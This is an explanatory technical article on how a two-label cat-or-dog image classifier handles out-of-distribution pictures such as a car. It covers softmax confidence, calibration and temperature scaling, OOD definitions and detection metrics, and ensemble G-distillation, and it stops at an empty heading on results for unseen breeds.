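# Natural out-of-distribution inputs: how a classifier should respond to an ordinary picture that fits none of its classes

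## How a cat-or-dog classifier answers, and how its confidence is measured

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it by collecting photographs, labeling each one correctly, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers on those photographs mostly match the labels. Some classifiers have thousands of labels, but a very simple one has just two, "cat" and "dog".

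A user can give the cat-or-dog classifier a photograph of a car. Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, use this example of a natural out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a picture that is likely among natural images in general but does not come from the distribution of the labelled training data. The photograph may be sharp and well lit, but neither class is correct, and the classifier will still output an answer.

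### From pixels to a percentage

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (in the common ReLU design, negative sums become zero). The last layer outputs one raw score per label, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative.

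A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total:

p(cat) = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

If the scores are 4 for cat and −1 for dog, their exponentials are e^4 = 54.60 and e^−1 = 0.37, which add up to 54.97. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 99.3% cat and 0.7% dog. Any picture with these scores gets the same output, even if it shows neither animal.

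The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the classifier cannot express "neither". The closest it can come is 50% for each, which is also the correct output for a blurred animal that could equally well be either. Softmax uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of −50 and −55 also give 99.3% cat. Even if a picture of a car produced two very low scores because it resembles neither animal, the probabilities would not show this.

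Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) report in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that a popular network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, will typically give a high probability to some arbitrary class when a picture belongs to none of its classes. In their examples from several networks, a few of the answers are defensible and others are entirely wrong.

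### Why training leaves the car open

Training lowers a number called the loss. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, averaged over all training pictures. An algorithm changes the weights many times, each time by a little in whatever direction lowers this average.

Every term in that average comes from a picture of a cat or a dog. Two networks that give the same outputs on all of those pictures have the same loss, even if their outputs on pictures of cars are very different. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) offer this as a simple explanation for the confident errors they observe, since the loss is "unregulated and unstable" wherever the training data has no examples. Shafaei and colleagues conclude more generally that, without further assumptions, a network's outputs on OOD inputs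 can be arbitrarily bad.

The classifier's answer to a picture of neither animal is unconstrained, but it is also often confident, partly because of what training does once the network gets nearly all its training pictures right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the loss can still fall at that stage if the network becomes more confident. Widening the gap between the cat and dog scores from 5 to 10 cuts the loss on a correctly labelled cat from about 0.0067 to 0.00005. Training therefore rewards wide gaps on cats and dogs, and no term in the loss penalises wide gaps on other pictures.

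Another part of the reason is geometric. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU networks almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input. A straight line leading away from the data eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the scores usually grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax approaches 100%. However, the result concerns inputs at unlimited distances, and pictures can't be arbitrarily far from the training data because a pixel has a maximum brightness. The result makes confident answers to strange inputs less surprising, but it does not prove that any particular picture of a car will be classified as 99%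 cat.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. They found in 2017 that the networks of the day were poorly calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 4.9 points for a much older five-layer network, though that network was less accurate.

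The definition of calibration assumes that each picture has a right answer among the labels. For car photographs, both "cat" and "dog" are wrong, so a calibrated classifier would have to report zero confidence. A two-label softmax cannot do this, however well it is trained, because its two probabilities sum to 1 and the larger is always at least 50%.

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number T, the temperature. After training, the engineer freezes the weights and finds the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled photographs the network has not seen. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. In the worked case, a temperature of 2 turns the scores 4 and −1 into 2 and −0.5, and the output falls from 99.3% to 92.4% cat. A temperature of 5 brings it to 73.1%. The chosen label stays the same, because dividing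 two numbers by the same positive number does not change which is larger. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling shrank the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and they prove some of what practitioners had assumed. Raising the temperature always makes the classifier's probabilities more even. The best temperature is easy to find as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out photographs. If it makes none, perhaps because there are too few photographs, the fit pushes the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 100%, the opposite of what the engineer wanted.

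Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out photographs come from the same distribution as the training data, so the fitted temperature reflects how overconfident the network is about ordinary cats and dogs. A car with a score gap of 5 gets exactly the same correction as a cat with a score gap of 5. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data moved away from the training distribution, which suggests that the correction is likely to be too small for data from other distributions.

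### Ambiguous pictures and missing data

An output of 50% cat and 50% dog can have different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put even odds on both questions, but can resolve only the second, by checking a dictionary.

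Aleatoric uncertainty, like the coin's, comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph shows a distant furry shape that could be either animal. More training photographs will not reduce it, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something extra about each case can (a second photograph from closer up, say). Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as training data accumulates. An example is the uncertainty about a dog whose breed was absent from training. Such a picture is called an unfamiliar but applicable input, since one of the labels does fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter if the classifier has to answer regardless. It matters when the system can decline to answer or ask for more data.

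The car picture doesn't fit this scheme well. It is an inapplicable input, meaning that none of the labels fits it. The network lacks data on cars, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, but an engineer who added car photographs to the training data would have no correct label to give them.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes this scheme, arguing that researchers use the two words for several distinct mathematical quantities and that two concepts are too few for everything they want to measure. It also lists as misleading the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The meaning of a high "epistemic uncertainty" on a picture of a car therefore depends on which quantity the method computes.

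### Scoring the probabilities

Negative log likelihood (NLL) is the training loss computed on test pictures. If a classifier gives the correct labels of three pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.51 and 4.61, and the NLL is their average, 1.74. A lower NLL is better. The confident mistake on the third picture accounts for most of the total. A probability of exactly zero would make the NLL infinite, so Li and Hoiem clip all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing it.

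Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers. If 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 95% and 54 are right (90%), and the other 40 have a confidence of 70% and 24 are right (60%), the gaps are 5 and 10 points. The ECE is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Li and Hoiem use 10 bins with equal numbers of answers, so figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable. A low ECE does not prove that a classifier is useful. On a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a classifier that answered "50% cat" to every picture would have an ECE of zero.

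Li and Hoiem devised E99, the error rate among answers given with at least 99% confidence, to catch highly confident mistakes. If 12 of 400 such answers are wrong, E99 is 3%, whereas a well-calibrated classifier should stay below 1%. They trained a cat-or-dog network on 20 breeds of dog and 9 of cat, then tested it on new photographs of those breeds and on 8 breeds it had never seen. E99 was 0.39% on the seen breeds and 5.25% on the unseen ones. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 0.07% and 2.2%, which still left the unseen breeds at more than twice the acceptable rate. The unseen breeds are unfamiliar but applicable inputs. Li and Hoiem explicitly set aside inapplicable ones, such as a picture of a pizza, so their figures are not evidence about the car.

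### Scoring the detection of foreign pictures

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) requires a correct label, and a picture of a car has none when the only choices are "cat" and "dog". For pictures that fit neither class, researchers usually measure how well a score separates them from pictures of cats and dogs. A simple out-of-distribution (OOD) score is one minus the classifier's confidence, which treats low confidence as a sign that the picture fits neither class.

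AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is easiest to understand as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gives this interpretation. Suppose two cars score 0.30 and 0.02, and two pets score 0.05 and 0.01. The car scores higher in three of the four possible car-pet pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A detector with no information gets 50%.

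AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier could be over 95% confident on every car and still reach an AUROC of 100%, provided it was even more confident on every pet. With two labels and this score, temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC, because dividing every score gap by the same number leaves the gaps in the same order. Using it to improve calibration on cats and dogs therefore does not help detect the cars.

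The false-alarm rate at 95% detection describes a detector's performance at a single threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, then measure the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake. If the threshold that catches 95 of 100 cars also flags 30 of 200 pets, the rate is 15%. Lower is better, and a useless detector gets about 95%.

Papers compute this last figure, usually labelled "FPR95", in two ways, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as the positive class, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats the in-distribution inputs as the positive class. The threshold then has to accept 95% of the pets, and the reported figure is the share of cars it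 also accepts. At that threshold, the same detector from the example might accept 40 of the 100 cars, which would make its FPR95 40% instead of 15%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers in the field for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation.

### Five responses to the car

Researchers disagree about what ought to happen when the car arrives, and their answers fall into five groups:

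- Copied uncertainty: an engineer trains several networks separately, averages their probabilities, and trains one further network to reproduce those averages on a large pool of unlabeled pictures.
- An even answer: the engineer trains the classifier to output equal probabilities, here 50% cat and 50% dog, on a collection of outside images.
- Refusal: the system declines to choose a label, or chooses an added label that means "neither".
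- Denial that such a classifier can tell: training on cats and dogs alone gives a network no reliable basis for recognising that a car is foreign.
- Naming the car: a general model, free of the two-label list, should answer that the picture shows a car.

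## What it means for a car picture to lie in the support of the input distribution

An engineer choosing among these responses needs to know which pictures they apply to. Englesson and Azizpour define a group of inputs that includes the car picture but excludes random noise. Their definition depends on how common car pictures are in the world, which is easy to confuse with how common they are among the labelled photographs.

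### The definition and the class it leaves out

Write x for a picture and y for a label, and let Y be the set of task labels, here cat and dog. P(x, y) is the density with which picture x turns up together with the correct label y, and P(x) is the density with which x turns up at all. (Any exact arrangement of pixels has a probability of practically zero, but densities still show which arrangements are likelier than others.) Englesson and Azizpour define the OOD set O as

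O = {x : P(x, y) ≈ 0 for every y in Y}

A picture belongs to O if it is very unlikely to turn up as a cat and very unlikely to turn up as a dog. They then use P(x) to pick out two parts of this set:

- natural: the pictures in O with P(x) > ε, where ε is a small positive number
- unnatural: the pictures with P(x) ≈ 0

In this definition, an input is natural if it comes from the support of P(x). In mathematics, the support of a distribution is roughly the region where its density is above zero. A noisy camera sensor could in principle produce any pattern of pixels, so the support in this sense might include every possible picture. The threshold ε avoids this by requiring a non-negligible density.

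The difficulty appears as soon as one tries to compute P(x). The usual rule is to add up the joint densities over all labels, which with two labels gives

P(x) = P(x, cat) + P(x, dog)

For any picture in O, both terms on the right are near 0, so their sum can't exceed ε. The natural part of O would then be empty, so the car could not belong to it.

Englesson and Azizpour deal with this in a footnote. Adding over Y does not give P(x), they point out, because Y covers only the current task and leaves out a "negative" class. With that class restored, the sum becomes

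P(x) = P(x, cat) + P(x, dog) + P(x, negative)

The last term covers every picture that shows neither animal. Suppose 2% of the pictures in a pool show cats, 2% show dogs, 5% show cars and 91% show other things.

| Kind of picture | with label cat | with label dog | with label negative | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Dogs | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Other things | 0 | 0 | 91% | 91% |

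The cars have zeros under both task labels, which puts them in O, and a total of 5%, which puts them in the natural part. Without the "negative" column, their total would be 0. If an engineer keeps only the cats and dogs for training, the collection is half cats and half dogs, with cars still at 0.

The percentages in the table describe whole kinds of picture, whereas ε is a threshold on the density of a single picture. Englesson and Azizpour give no value for ε with the definition. This hardly matters for cars, which are common in almost any general collection of photographs. But if something appears only once in ten million pictures, such as an unusual piece of laboratory equipment, whether a picture of it lies in the support could depend on the choice of ε or of the pool.

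### Three readings of "training data density"

Whether the car picture lies where the density of the training data is non-negligible depends on what "training data" means and where one measures the density. Defining natural OOD inputs as those that lie in such regions may therefore not be an accurate paraphrase of the original definition.

If the training data is the labelled photographs, the paraphrase is false, because none of them shows a car and the car picture lies outside their support. Much of the literature uses "support" this way. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) describes the OOD region as the part of the input space where the support of the in-distribution is negligible. *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Kong and colleagues) takes the support of the distribution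 behind the training set as its in-distribution set. On this usage, an OOD input cannot lie in the support, by definition.

The paraphrase works if the training data includes a broad unlabeled pool. Englesson and Azizpour seem to have something like this in mind, since they mention Li and Hoiem's use of a large unlabeled dataset right after the car example. But the pool has to contain cars, or at least come from a source that would include them. A million unlabeled photographs from animal shelters would probably not put the car near a region of high density.

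One can also measure density in the network's feature space. Several detection methods do this by estimating how densely the training pictures fill that space, where each picture is represented by the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes from it. Vernekar and colleagues object that this departs from the usual definition of OOD, because the in-distribution is a distribution over pixels. They add that the result depends heavily on which features the network has learned. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may have kept little of what makes a car look like a car, so the car's features could fall among the dogs' or far from both classes. The same photograph could be inside the support for one network and outside it for another.

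For the car to be a natural OOD input, then, P(x) has to be the broad distribution of pictures, measured over pixels.

### Why a density estimate can mislead

Even when the distribution is fixed, density is not a safe test of whether a picture is OOD. An engineer might train a generative model on the labelled photographs to estimate p(x), then flag any new picture with a low estimated density. Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain why this fails in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They discuss an earlier finding by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

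Zhang and Wischik argue that this follows from ordinary probability rather than a fault peculiar to neural networks. Their example uses single numbers instead of pictures. The training data come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data come from a much narrower bell curve with the same mean. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average log density under the training distribution is about −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the OOD data. The OOD data score higher because they all lie near the peak, even though the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

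When a distribution has many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain hardly any of its samples. A bell curve in d dimensions is densest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, that distance would be about 55 standard deviations. The paper therefore proposes checking whether an input falls in the "typical set", where samples actually land, but it also reports that the results vary drastically from one generative model to another on the same pair of datasets. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the possibility that the models' density estimates are themselves inaccurate, which would be a separate cause of the same failures.

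The problem also occurs with DNA sequences. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a model gave OOD and in-distribution sequences largely overlapping densities, with an AUROC of only 62.6%. This was partly because the share of the letters G and C in a sequence affected its density, and could make an OOD sequence's density higher than an in-distribution one's.

Zhang and Wischik's remedy is to compare an input's density under the in-distribution with its density under some alternative distribution. They show that the ratio of the two is the best possible score if the alternative is known exactly, and that many successful methods in effect use a stand-in for it. One method they describe uses a distribution of general images, which is close to the broad P(x) in Englesson and Azizpour's footnote. A car picture has high density under that distribution and density near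 0 under the distribution of labelled pets, so the ratio identifies it as out-of-distribution.

A less obvious picture shows that the size of each group also matters. Suppose a blurred, furry shape is 20 times as dense among the cats and dogs of the invented pool as among everything else. Other pictures outnumber pets by 96 to 4, or 24 to 1, so the odds that the shape comes from outside the two classes are 24 to 20, a probability of about 55%. If half of the pool were pets, the probability would be below 5%.

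### Sorting the examples

The table below applies the definition to several inputs. In it, P(x, y) is the distribution of the labelled photographs, and P(x) is the broad distribution of pictures.

| Input | Density among labelled photographs | Density among pictures in general | Does a label fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pizza, airplane | near 0 | non-negligible | no | natural OOD, inapplicable |
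| Dog of an unseen breed | near 0 | non-negligible | yes | natural OOD, unfamiliar but applicable |
| Dog beside a car | depends on the collection | non-negligible | partly | unsettled |
| Random noise | near 0 | near 0 | no | unnatural OOD |
| Cat with an adversarial pattern | near 0 | near 0 | yes | unnatural OOD |

The same is true of the pizza and airplane pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses an airplane as its example of a picture given to a cat-dog classifier.

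Whether an unseen breed is OOD depends on what P(x, y) describes. Suppose the training photographs show 20 breeds of dog but no borzois. If P(x, y) describes only those photographs, a borzoi has a density near 0 and belongs to O. If it describes the whole world of pictures with their correct labels, borzois occur in it with the label "dog" and are not OOD. Englesson and Azizpour's text supports both readings. They describe O as the samples outside the training distribution, which suggests the first reading, but their footnote treats P(x, y) and P(x) as parts of one broad distribution. Their examples don't settle the question either, because the car fits no label, whereas Li and Hoiem, whom they cite in the next sentence, tested unseen breeds and set inapplicable inputs aside.

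How a classifier should treat a picture of a dog beside a car depends on what is in the training set and how people labelled it. If the set contains dogs in driveways and car parks, the picture is an ordinary example. If every training photograph is a close-up of one animal, a street scene with a small dog in a corner is much more unusual, although "dog" is still a defensible answer. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) had the same problem in *ImageNet-OOD* when they collected OOD pictures for ImageNet classifiers. "Scuba diver" was a known class and "aqualung" was a candidate for an unknown one, but nearly all the pictures in both showed a diver wearing an aqualung. It took them 20 hours to choose 637 classes that people could tell apart from the known ones, and another 6 hours to remove pictures that might be mislabelled.

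Random noise has little density anywhere, and neither label fits it. An adversarial pattern is a change to the pixels, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network err. Englesson and Azizpour connect the unnatural part of O with defence against such attacks. The usual explanation is geometric. Vernekar and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that real images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Moving a cat picture slightly, straight off this surface, produces an image that a camera would be unlikely to record, even though it may still look like a cat. The car picture is on the surface, in a different place from the pictures of cats and dogs.

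Unlike noise, the altered cat still has a correct label. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes the change as artificial and typically aimed at a specific model. Another classifier might label the same picture correctly.

Text classifiers face similar cases. RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a model that sorts English restaurant reviews into positive and negative and then receives a text in Hungarian, and concludes that nobody should apply the model to it. If the Hungarian text is also a restaurant review, it is still positive or negative, so it is closer to the unseen breed than to the car. An English train timetable, which is neither, would be a closer match for the car.

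### Defining OOD by label meaning, density or failure

The definition above is one of several in use. Ming, Yin and Li note in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have no consensus on what OOD data is. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They criticise the definition of OOD as any difference in distribution and divide the term into four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

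The most common approach defines OOD by the meaning of the labels. Ming and colleagues describe the usual evaluation, in which a picture is OOD if its content belongs to none of the classes, such as a cow given to a cat-or-dog model. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) defend this kind of test over treating any second dataset as OOD. They argue that the distinctions of practical interest are differences in meaning for a specified context. By this standard the car is OOD and the borzoi is not. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that a model should generalise to known classes whose appearance has changed and detect only the new classes.

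The meaning of a label is less precise than it looks. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or just an unfamiliar animal. To avoid such cases, they widened each known class to the most general category that still kept it apart from the others, and excluded everything in the widened classes from their OOD set. For cats and dogs, the same rule would probably widen the classes to the cat and dog families, so lions and wolves would no longer be safe examples of OOD inputs, but the car still would be.

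A classifier also should not be trusted with some pictures that fit one of its labels. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a change in appearance can make the task itself ill-posed even though the set of labels is unchanged. For example, the true label of a dog photographed in near darkness is still "dog", but the pixels may no longer show it. The paper recommends treating such inputs as OOD and discarding the predictions.

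Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classify inputs by both appearance and meaning. Inputs are "shifted" if they look different from the training data but mean the same, "near OOD" if they look similar but mean something else, and "far OOD" if they differ in both respects. A cartoon of a cat would be shifted, a fox on a lawn near OOD, and a car usually far OOD. This scheme has the advantage that it distinguishes the fox from the car in how hard they are to detect, but it requires a way to measure both kinds of similarity.

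In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) judge a picture by whether the particular classifier gets it right, rather than by the input distribution. If f(x) is the classifier's answer and y the true class, which may be one the classifier has no label for, the system should accept the picture when f(x) = y and reject it when f(x) ≠ y. It should therefore reject every car, because a cat-or-dog classifier cannot answer "car". It should accept a borzoi that the classifier calls a dog and an altered cat that the classifier still calls a cat, but reject an ordinary tabby that the classifier calls a dog.

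Averly and Chao support the model-specific view by comparing two networks on pictures of known ImageNet classes in unusual styles. On one such set, a standard ResNet50 classified 36.2% of the pictures correctly, while a version of the same architecture from CLIP, a model pre-trained on more diverse data, classified 60.6% correctly. At least 24% of the pictures were therefore acceptable for CLIP but not for the standard network. Accepting the whole set would let through many errors on either network, and rejecting it would discard many correct answers. On a set of newer photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, the standard network did better, classifying 72.4% correctly compared with 59.5% for CLIP.

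This definition suits a user who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer, and *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts the same goal of accepting only correctly classified inputs from known classes. But it counts lucky guesses as successes. If the sentiment model guessed at random on Hungarian reviews, it would be right about half the time, and those answers would count as acceptable. The definition also treats the misread tabby and the car the same way, although more training on the two labels could correct only the first mistake.

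The choice of definition also changes which detectors look good. Yang and colleagues report that several sophisticated detectors lose their advantage over the plain confidence score when tested on catching the classifier's errors. Their own experiments suggest that these detectors respond more to unusual appearance than to new classes. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction did not change, but the picture's rank by two detectors' scores dropped by nearly 40%.

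The disagreement over the car picture is small. The picture is OOD whether we judge by the meaning of the labels, its low density among the labelled photographs, or the classifier's failure on it.

### What the correct confidence on a car would be

Agreeing that the car is OOD does not settle what probabilities the classifier should report for it. Englesson and Azizpour want high uncertainty on every input in O. But a two-label softmax always gives at least one label a probability of 50% or more, and the classifier's accuracy on cars is zero, so its confidence on them exceeds its accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

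A mixed set of pictures can hide this gap. Suppose a classifier labels seven pets correctly and three cars as cats, all with 70% confidence. Seven of its ten answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But its confidence is 30 points too low on the pets and 70 points too high on the cars, and a user looking at a single answer can't tell which applies.

Even this kind of balance is impossible when pets are rare. Only 4% of the pictures in the invented pool show a cat or a dog, so the classifier can be right on at most 4% of the pool. Its average confidence is at least 50%. The expected calibration error is therefore at least 46 percentage points, even if the classifier never confuses a cat with a dog and gives exactly 50% to everything else.

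A classifier with K labels must give its top label a probability of at least 1/K, which is 10% for ten labels and 0.1% for a thousand. Kim and colleagues tested a ten-class classifier on pictures from outside its classes and found that it called mountains "airplane" with an average confidence of about 0.4, where they regard 0.1 as ideal. Since mountains are never airplanes, even 0.1 is too high by 10 percentage points. A classifier with a thousand labels could come much closer to full calibration on such pictures without any new output, but the cat-or-dog classifier can't come close because its top probability is always at least 50%.

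Answering 50% cat and 50% dog is also a convention that does not follow from the distribution. The probability that a car picture shows a cat is its joint density with "cat" divided by its total density. In the invented pool, that is 0 divided by 5%, which is 0, and the same holds for "dog". Without the "negative" class, the total is also 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. An engineer may still prefer 50% each because it favours neither animal and warns the user, but the labelled data alone does not make it more correct than 90% cat.

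Researchers mostly avoid the problem. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the usual practice as reporting calibration error only for shifted inputs, whose labels still apply. To be fully calibrated on cars, the classifier would need a third output, the probability of "negative". It could then give the car 0% cat, 0% dog and 100% negative, which is the correct answer under the broad distribution in the footnote.

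## First view: copy an ensemble's uncertainty on unlabeled images

A cat-or-dog classifier with no output for "negative" can at best report low confidence on the car. The engineer then has to decide which pictures should get low confidence, and how low it should be. One way is to copy both from an ensemble of separately trained networks. A single network, the student, learns to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities on a broad pool of unlabeled images.

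Englesson and Azizpour point to this method directly after their car example. They cite the first version of Li and Hoiem's paper, which appeared in 2018 under the title *Reducing Overconfident Errors outside the Known Distribution*. The version published in 2020 reports mixed results for the method.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Two networks with the same design and the same training photographs end up with different weights, because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the photographs in a different random order. Both fit the labelled cats and dogs, but the loss does not determine their outputs on other pictures, so those outputs depend partly on chance. Li and Hoiem argue that the members of an ensemble may therefore make different predictions where training data is scarce, and that averaging these predictions appropriately lowers the confidence there.

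Suppose three members give the car probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.55 for "cat". The average is 0.61, so the ensemble answers "cat" with 61% confidence. The members' own confidences are 98%, 70% (for "dog") and 55%, which average 74%. The ensemble is less confident than its members are on average because they chose different labels.

With two labels, this is the only way it can happen. If the three probabilities for "cat" were 0.98, 0.80 and 0.62, the average would be 0.80, which is the members' average confidence. If all three members gave 0.97, the ensemble would give 0.97 too. Averaging therefore doesn't remove errors that the members share. Networks with the same design and training photographs are similar in many ways, and if a car's round headlights look enough like eyes to push every member towards "cat", adding more members will not help.

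Li and Hoiem illustrate the favourable case with artificial data whose inputs are points on a plane. They trained networks on 1,200 points from part of the plane and tested them across the whole plane. Individual networks made errors in different areas, and the ensemble averaged these differences out.

They also tried bagging, which makes the members differ by training each on a different random sample of the training photographs. It worked less well than training every member on all the photographs and relying on the random starts and random order alone.

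The drawback of an ensemble is that it needs more computation. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much per picture as a single network.

### G-distillation step by step

Distillation removes most of that cost by training one student to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. In plain distillation, the student learns only from the labelled photographs. Its answers to other pictures are then as unconstrained as those of any other network, and it may lose the benefit of averaging exactly where the benefit matters. Li and Hoiem proposed G-distillation (the G stands for "generalized") to fix this by adding an unlabeled pool:

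1. Train ten networks on the labelled photographs of cats and dogs.
2. Run all ten on every labelled photograph and every pool picture, and record the averaged probabilities.
3. Train one student to match these averages on both sets of pictures, and to give the right labels on the labelled set.
4. Put the student into use without the ten networks.

The loss has two parts. For a labelled photograph x with the correct label y, it is

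0.5 × L_cls(y, student(x)) + L_dis(ensemble(x), student(x))

For a pool picture, which has no y, only the L_dis part remains. L_cls is the usual training loss. L_dis is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. If q stands for the ensemble's probabilities and p for the student's,

L_dis = −q(cat) × ln p(cat) − q(dog) × ln p(dog)

This loss is smallest when p equals q. (Li and Hoiem first soften both sets of probabilities with a temperature, which these numbers leave out.) For the car with an average of 0.61, a student that assigned cat a probability of 0.98 would have a loss of 1.54, while one that assigned it 0.61 would have the lowest possible loss, 0.67. Training therefore lowers the student's probability towards 0.61.

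Distillation copies the ensemble's mistakes as closely as its doubts. All members call the car a cat with a probability of 0.97, so the same loss trains the student to do so too. A student that gave "cat" a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and it could reduce this to 0.13 by raising the probability to 0.97.

The method doesn't need a correct label for the car, so it can use pictures that fit neither class. A large unsorted pool is also likely to contain some cats and dogs. The ensemble should give most of those pictures a high probability for the right animal, so nobody has to remove them first. If the engineer skipped the ensemble and set a target of 50% for every picture in the pool, that target would be wrong for the cats and dogs.

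### What the pool has to contain

A student can copy the ensemble's answers only near the pictures it trains on, so the pool needs to cover both familiar inputs and the kinds of unfamiliar input that will appear later. In Li and Hoiem's two-dimensional experiment, a student that also trained on unlabeled points from the unfamiliar areas performed almost as well as the ensemble, while plain distillation failed to match the ensemble in those areas. On real photographs, G-distillation usually fell short of the ensemble. Li and Hoiem suggest that this is because nobody can sample the space of unfamiliar pictures densely enough.

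Their pool was also fairly small, as they sampled about one unlabeled picture for every four labeled ones. For the cat-or-dog task, the pictures came from ILSVRC12, the version of ImageNet used in a 2012 competition. Its thousand classes include about 120 breeds of dog, a few kinds of cat, about ten kinds of car, and pizza. The source therefore contained cars, as the definition of a natural OOD input requires.

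However, the student may have learned from very few of them. The Pets collection, which supplied the labelled photographs, has about 100 training pictures per breed. The 29 breeds used for training would have about 2,900 in total, and a quarter of that is about 725. An even sample of 725 pictures from a thousand classes would contain about 87 dogs and seven cars. If Li and Hoiem drew a new sample for each pass through the training data, the student would have learned from more.

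The pool probably also contained some of the breeds that the test was supposed to treat as new. Li and Hoiem made sure that no individual picture appeared in both the pool and the test set, but the pool could still contain other pictures of the same breeds. They tried to avoid this problem in pre-training, the stage before a network learns its specific task, by using Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the commonly used ImageNet, which almost always contains the classes they wanted to keep unseen. The student never received breed or cat-or-dog labels for the pool, but it did get the ensemble's answers to pictures like those in the test. A breed missing from both the labelled photographs and the pool would be a harder test.

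### Results on unseen breeds

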